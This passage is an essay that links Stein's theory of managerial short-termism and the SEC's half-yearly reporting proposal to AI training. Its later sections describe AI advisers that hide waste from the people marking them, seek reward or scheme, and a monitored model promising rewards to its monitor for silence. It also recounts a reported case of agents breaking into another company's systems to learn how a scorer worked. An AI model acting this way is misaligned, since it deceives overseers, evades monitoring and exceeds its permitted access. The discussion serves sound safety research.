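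Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen avoided part of this problem by studying when chief executives' shares vest, which is when they can first be sold. Boards usually fix these dates years in advance, so this year's investment opportunities can't have determined them. Investment still grew more slowly when more of an executive's shares were about to vest. In Stein's terms, π had risen for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Some of the cuts may have removed bad projects, but it is hard to see why those would become easier to spot as a vesting date approached.

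Stein's own example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that began financing small technology firms in 1980 and had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them by the end of 1984. The company's earnings did not include these firms' yearly losses until a new accounting standard required it in 1985. Over the next three years, these expenses averaged 18 percent of its profits. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. The accounting rule had not changed the small firms' economic value. Stein presents this single case as suggestive.

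Stephen Terry used a model of the whole economy to estimate how much growth is lost when managers cut research to meet analysts' profit forecasts. The loss he estimates is small in any one year, but it accumulates. Losing even a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year would leave an economy about 5 percent smaller after 54 years than it would otherwise have been.

### Evidence that the problem is small

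Steven Kaplan, a finance professor, points out that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades. If the early critics had been right, he argues, profits should have suffered by now, but they have been high. Mark Roe, a law professor, similarly argues that if the critics were right, stock-market pressure should have reduced research spending across the economy, and it has not.

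This is good evidence against a severe and worsening problem, but weaker evidence against the one Stein describes. The company in the worked example is worth $98 every year instead of $100. Its profits don't decline, and nobody can observe the missing $2. Research spending is also a poor test, because companies report it separately, and Stein expects managers to protect the investments that investors can see and cut the others. He warns that accounting data may therefore be unable to refute his theory.

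Another objection is that investors pay high prices for some young companies that have never made a profit, so they must be willing to wait. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2025), Amazon, Google and Meta spend billions a year on long-range projects even though they report their results every quarter.

Stein's reply concerns α₀. When a company's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, current earnings contain little information about that future, so investors hardly react to them. A money manager told him the analysts' joke about technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." An established company has more reason to worry about a bad quarter. The reply is therefore weaker for the three technology giants, which are established and have large earnings, although investors can easily see much of their long-range spending.

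Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and Jensen took this as a sign that managers had no reason to hold back. But suppose the returns on possible projects are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent. A manager who accepts anything above 10 percent will announce projects that return 30 percent on average, while one who insists on 33 percent will announce projects that average over 41 percent. Investors should like the second manager's announcements more, even though he rejects many more good projects.

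The same findings about buyouts support both sides. Kaplan found in the 1980s that companies cut costs and investment after investors bought them with borrowed money. Jensen's followers could see this as an end to waste, but Stein thought some of the costs cut might have been valuable investments that the accounts recorded as expenses.

The studies make a good case that some managers sacrifice value for the sake of the current share price, though how much companies lose is far less certain. The most persuasive evidence comes from the vesting dates.

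### The proposal for half-yearly reports

The United States is considering whether companies should report less often, partly in the hope that managers will plan further ahead. American companies have had to file quarterly reports since 1970. From 1955 until then, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required only a half-yearly report between annual ones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026).

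Supporters of less frequent reporting often cite short-termism. Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) describes a petition in which the Long-Term Stock Exchange blamed mandatory quarterly reports for short-term pressure and too little investment in innovation. President Trump called for half-yearly reporting in 2025, and on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies choose it. According to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company could tick a box each year to replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report containing the same kinds of information.

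When the SEC asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018, it received nearly 100 letters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022). This time it received more than 200,000, and the overwhelming majority opposed the change, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Rice Business' *The 10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?* Opponents, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, warn that investors would have less equal access to information, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026).

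The accounting scholars' letter on the Harvard forum supports the option. It cites a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006, in which about 80 percent of quarterly reports came out after the company had announced its earnings. Share prices barely moved when those reports appeared. The scholars think the reports are still valuable as a standard record that makes companies comparable.

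Their finding also suggests that the change would do little about short-termism. A manager who wants to impress investors cares about the earnings announcement, which many companies would still make every quarter. Britain has already dropped its requirement, but fewer than 10 percent of companies there had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 7* (2025). Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at an American conference in October 2026 expected that larger companies might keep publishing quarterly figures because of pressure from analysts.

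Stein's model doesn't clearly favour fewer reports either. Managers would have fewer occasions to inflate their earnings, but investors would have less to go on and would probably give each report more weight. In *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Marcie Frost, who runs the Californian pension fund CalPERS, recommends discouraging companies from forecasting their own quarterly earnings. Such forecasts give managers a public target that they may sacrifice value to meet, so her suggestion addresses the incentive more directly than less frequent reporting would.

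The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. On 23 November, the law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that final versions of the SEC's main proposals were expected in early 2027. That would be quick, because SEC rules have historically taken about 18 months from proposal to adoption, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026). On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported four professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms.

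### From investors to AI overseers

The town's engineers could end up in the same position as Stein's investors. Suppose they know that advisers make their plans look better by adding impressive features, such as an elegant promenade, and paying for them out of the drainage budget. The engineers can't see the missing drainage, but they know roughly how much an adviser usually cuts, so they lower every mark accordingly, and their marks are right on average. An adviser that left the drainage alone would submit a plainer plan and get a lower mark than its rivals, because the engineers would assume that it too had cut the drainage. Training would therefore teach it to cut drainage and spend the money on impressive features.

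The town could easily miss this. If it compared the engineers' marks with the true quality of the plans, it would find no bias and might conclude that the marks were safe to train on, even though every plan was worse than it needed to be. An overseer who can't be fooled on average can therefore still reward waste. This failure is different from one where a misleading letter persuades the overseer.

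The adviser may also face less restraint than a manager does. In the worked example, the manager stops at *b* = 2 because 60 percent of his concern is for the company's true value. An adviser trained only on marks puts all its weight on the mark, so *w* = 1. In the formula *b* = 3*w*/(1 − *w*), the inflation grows without limit as *w* approaches 1. In practice something else would limit the inflation, such as engineers noticing that a plan had no drainage.

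The theory suggests showing the engineers whatever they can't currently see. They could require a separate budget for drainage, just as accountants list research apart from other costs. But Bebchuk and Stole's result suggests that if the engineers can see how much a plan spends on drainage but can't judge the design, an adviser may earn higher marks by specifying far more pipe than the town needs.

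The comparison fails in one important respect, because profits eventually arrive. An investor who overpaid for the harbour company loses money, and over many years and companies, investors can learn how much managers inflate their earnings. Stein's investors need that knowledge to correct for the inflation accurately. The manager's concern for true value also depends on later profits, because he will receive part of them through the shares he keeps.

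Nobody will correct the engineers' marks in this way before 2080. The engineers can learn from shorter projects how much advisers usually hide, but not whether the same correction is right for a fifty-year plan. If they correct too little, they will overrate the plans and reward the waste. Marks checked only against later marks have the same weakness as chained forecasts. Share prices also depend partly on what the next buyer will pay, but the company's actual payouts continue to affect them, and the marks have nothing equivalent.

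## How long-term aims can arise under a present-tense score

Nothing that happens on the coast can change the adviser's marks, so training never directly rewards the adviser for a good result in 2080. It could still come to care about 2080, or about marks in later years. Its developers might choose between versions based on their later results, the habit of planning for 2080 might become a desire for a particular outcome in 2080, or the adviser might expect somebody to reward it later.

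### Selection between versions

Suppose a company trains twenty versions of the adviser at γ = 0 and sends each to a different town. One version argues in its first letter for a friendlier panel, giving up a little of that year's mark for higher marks later. Training discourages this, but if the company adds up the marks after six years and replaces the lowest-scoring versions with copies of the highest-scoring ones, it favors the version that argued. If the company compares the condition of the walls instead, it selects versions by what happens on the coast, even though no mark depends on that.

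Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection of this kind can undo short-sighted training. Their test was a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its own past self, with these rewards:

| Last round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

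Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An agent trained at γ = 0 should defect, much as it should press the button, and with ordinary training it almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still pushed it to defect, but the selection favoured cooperators because, under the payoffs in the table, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

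This happened even when agents were selected after every round on that round's reward alone. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it is already receiving the benefit. The company would therefore have the same problem if it compared only this year's marks, because versions that won over their panels last year would be ahead.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. Cooperation then fell to nearly the ordinary level, although populations of ten with selection every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The company could likewise move its advisers to new towns every year. This would help against a version that cultivates its own panel, but not against one that changes a national guideline all the panels use.

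Rotation also failed in the researchers' more complicated test, a simulated news service whose article recommendations change its readers' interests. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate faster but also changed readers' interests more. Rotating them did not significantly reduce this change, perhaps because the groups of readers had grown so different that no recommender suited them all.

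Developers rarely run population-based training on the scale of these experiments, but they do compare versions and adjust their training methods. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this could have the same effect, but leaves open whether it is strong enough. Picking the best of sixteen versions gives at most four bits of information, enough to answer four yes-or-no questions about the adviser's design. That is very little compared with the many thousands of adjustments in training, but it could still be enough to choose between two versions that already differ in whether they cultivate their panels.

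### Cooperation without selection

Krueger and colleagues also found some cooperation without any selection between agents. They used Q-learning at γ = 0, which here meant estimating each action's value from the average reward that had followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs.

The averages mislead the agent because its actions come in streaks. When it has been cooperating, a single defection earns 1/2, so defecting looks attractive. It then defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, and lowers its estimate of defecting until cooperating looks better again. But this result appeared only when the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

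Economists have since studied a similar effect between separate learning programs, because it could let pricing software keep prices high without an agreement. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call it "spontaneous coupling". When two programs cooperate, each learns that cooperating with a cooperating partner earns a high reward. If one starts defecting, the other soon follows, and both learn that defecting now earns a low reward. Because they have hardly tried cooperating since, their estimates of its reward are still high, and both go back to it. In the paper's mathematical model, the effect disappears if the programs update their estimates for all actions at the same rate.

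Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that such cooperation eventually collapses in a class of competitive games if the programs keep trying other actions. The collapse can take an extremely long time when the discount factor is high. They also cite simulations in which collusion did not last when the discount factor was low, which is mildly reassuring about γ = 0. However, their proof covers two programs playing each other, while Krueger's agent was playing against its own past self.

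### Three aims behind the same marks

Even if the company never compares versions, the marks do not determine what the adviser has learned to want. It may want a dry coast in 2080, high marks, or only to write the kinds of letter that have earned high marks before. As long as the engineers judge well, an adviser with any of these aims writes the same letters.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three families of motive that, in the ideal case, lead to identical behavior in training and different behavior afterwards. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or want to be the system that developers end up using. "Schemers" have some other long-term goal and perform well in training to gain power to pursue it later. "Kludges" are collections of habits that happen to score well. An adviser that wants a dry coast is a schemer only if it hides a disagreement with the engineers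 about what the coast should be like.

One argument that training would favour long-term goals is that they are simpler because they need no end date, so "keep the coast dry" may be easier to learn than "get a high mark by Friday". *Non-myopia stories* also reports Hubinger's argument that training could extend an aim further into the future because doing so raises the score. Suppose the adviser has come to like concrete walls and loses marks whenever a shingle beach would be better. If it began to care about concrete walls in later decades, it would have a reason to recommend the beach now, avoid correction, and wait. Its marks would rise, so training would reinforce the change. Training could also raise the marks by making the adviser care about what the engineers want, but Hubinger argues that this change may be harder to make.

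*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect the opposite. A schemer has to keep reasoning that high marks are worth having only because they serve its real goal. It never needs that step to score well in training, so the step may disappear and leave a system that simply wants high marks.

Habits could also be enough to earn a high score. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* doubted that rewarding an AI for collecting stamps would make it want stamps, and expected it to repeat whatever had brought stamps before. Another replied that a planner would do better in new situations because it could foresee a loss without suffering it first. If the second commenter is right, the adviser is more likely to develop a real aim when its training includes many different coasts.

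*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to misbehave. Training can reward secret misbehaviour only if it produces results before the score arrives, which for the adviser is within a week. This limit doesn't rule out long-term aims, because a want that forms within a week may concern things decades away, just as children plan careers longer than they have been alive.

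### Telling the aims apart

To find out which adviser it has, the town needs situations in which the three would act differently. It could try these:

| Situation | Wants a dry coast | Wants high marks | Has useful habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town lets the adviser enter its own mark | Declines if accepting would end its influence | Enters the top mark | Probably writes an ordinary letter |
| A private trial shows the adviser that the engineers' favourite design fails | Has a reason to warn them, even for a lower mark | Recommends the design if it expects the engineers to stay loyal to it | Probably recommends what it usually does |
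| The town says that nobody will mark this letter | Takes as much care as before | Has less reason to take care | Probably takes as much care as before |

The test in the first row is a version of what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants only its current reward should do so, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to use it.

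All three tests can mislead. The adviser may not believe the offer. An adviser that wants a dry coast may keep quiet about the failed design to preserve the engineers' trust for a more important letter. One that wants marks may write every letter as if somebody will mark it. Redwood points out that training could favour this habit, because a system that relaxes whenever it thinks it is unobserved will sometimes be wrong and lose reward.

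The tests also stop working if developers train on the results. Suppose the company discards every adviser that gives itself the top mark when offered the chance. It would again be selecting between versions, this time for the ability to pass its test. The survivors may include honest advisers, advisers that have learned to distrust such offers, and advisers that decline because they want to stay in use. Redwood considers the last group more dangerous than simple reward-seekers because it is harder to detect.

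Redwood sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that reward hacking alone doesn't establish this, because habits and scheming can produce the same hacks. A reward-seeking AI is more worrying than one with bad habits, because it could look for entirely new ways to get reward, while the one with bad habits would probably repeat the old ones.

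Real systems may also have mixed motives. Suppose the adviser cares mostly about marks and slightly about concrete on the coast. It would still give itself the top mark in the first test, so the test would miss its interest in concrete. That interest could still decide every choice between plans with equal marks. Redwood suspects that long-term wants would gain influence if a system reflected on its own goals, because a system that wants reward now has little reason to make sure it still wants reward later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* grants that reflection may be the main cause of AI motives, and that its model leaves reflection out.

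### Rewards promised for later

An adviser that wants high marks might accept them from somebody other than the engineers. Suppose a contractor promises that if the adviser recommends its concrete, then in 2040 it will change this letter's mark in the town's archive from 7 to 1,000. The adviser thinks there is a 1 percent chance the contractor will keep its promise. The promise is worth about 10 points to the adviser if it cares about the mark in the archive, which is more than the engineers could ever offer, but nothing if it cares only about the mark the engineers enter this week.

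Ordinary training can't show which of these the adviser cares about, because nobody changes old marks during training. If the contractor's concrete were clearly worse, the letter would lose marks and training would discourage the adviser from favouring it. But if two kinds of concrete earn the same mark, the adviser can favour the contractor's without losing marks, so training won't correct it.

Redwood Research describes a more serious case, in which developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. The monitored copy could argue that once it has taken control, it will reward the monitor for staying silent. The reward would take almost none of its resources by then, so the monitor might expect one even without a promise. Redwood counters that a monitor may be too short-sighted to care about such rewards. Developers could also delete the monitor's records so that nobody could later go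 back and reward that particular run, although a future AI might find other ways to reward it.

Another remedy is to give the system what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that a want that is easy to satisfy isn't dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to escape the developers' control. It compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog that obeys its trainer when obedience is the best way to get food, but is less obedient if the trainer can't see it or somebody has spilled food nearby. If the town gave the adviser top marks whatever it wrote, the contractor's offer would be less tempting, at least if the adviser didn't want ever higher marks, but the marks would no longer give it a reason to write good letters.

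### Cooperation between letters

An adviser that cares only about this year's mark might still help next year's adviser if it believes that every year's adviser reasons the same way. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains this with a button that gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Suppose the agent is sure that its predecessor made the same choice it is about to make. If it presses the button, it expects 1 − 10 = −9, because its predecessor's press costs it 10 in this episode. If it doesn't press, it expects 0. It therefore refrains, although it can't change what its predecessor did. This reasoning is called superrationality. The adviser could likewise argue for a friendlier panel next year because it believes that last year's adviser, reasoning the same way, must have done so too.

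An agent can also behave this way because it is unsure which step it is at. In the post's example, Alice and Bob each care only about their own reward. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1, so each does better to defect when the other cooperates. This changes if there is a 50 percent chance that somebody swaps their actions before giving the rewards. Defecting against a cooperator then brings an average of 0.5, which is worse than the 1 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also averages 0.5, which is better than the −1 for defecting. Each therefore does better to cooperate whatever the other does. Similarly, an adviser that couldn't tell this year's letter from next year's would have a selfish reason to be kind to next year's adviser.

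The main reply is that gradient training penalizes an agent for acting on such reasoning. Pressing the button earns one point more than refraining, whatever the agent's predecessor did. Under policy gradients, the predecessor's action is a separate random draw from the same policy, so its effect on the reward cancels out on average, as the effect of tampering does under decoupled approval. Training therefore favours pressing, even when the agent has a good argument for refraining.

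A commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect if the training includes similar enough situations. The commenter adds, citing Krueger and colleagues, that selection between whole agents could bring cooperation back. *Non-myopia stories* adds two exceptions. Training can't correct a system after the training has ended, and it doesn't penalize cooperation that happens to raise the current reward.

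Some beliefs may never lower the agent's score in training. Suppose the adviser thinks it may be in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards advisers for helping it. If the adviser still writes the same high-scoring letters because of this belief, training has little or nothing to correct. The commenter considers this a remaining concern.

Xu and Hubinger suggest designing agents with a "dumb" decision theory. These agents would always defect against copies of themselves and never doubt which step they were at. Another commenter thought that controlling an AI's beliefs this precisely would probably be about as hard as aligning it.

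### Long-term work for short-term rewards

Carlsmith argues that a system with only short-term goals could still do much of the long-term work people want. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests plans and next steps, and cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best way to earn its reward may be to plan a year ahead and suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars.

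This is close to what the town hopes to get from its adviser. However, Carlsmith's example assumes that the AI can't seize control of the reward process. A short deadline doesn't ensure this, because the AI could still seize control before the deadline if it is able to. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

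If the AI can't take over the reward process but can fool the person, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for taking power. The town might then get a bad wall, but the adviser would have no reason to use the wall for its own purposes.

He has several doubts about his own case. Some tasks may be so hard that people can't check even the steps. Developers may not have enough control over what their systems learn to want. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one, and systems trained directly on long-term goals might outperform short-term planners.

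The doubt about control is especially serious for the adviser. Carlsmith thinks that training a system to optimize for the long term makes long-term goals more likely, even if the episodes are short. The engineers train the adviser this way, because they mark each letter on how well it plans for 2080. Carlsmith's example assumes that the AI cares only about its next reward, but this kind of training may produce an AI that cares about more than that.

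He also doubts that developers will avoid long-term goals, even where short-term ones would be enough, because companies want results a year or more ahead. Safety training adds to the pressure toward long-term goals, because a developer who trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.
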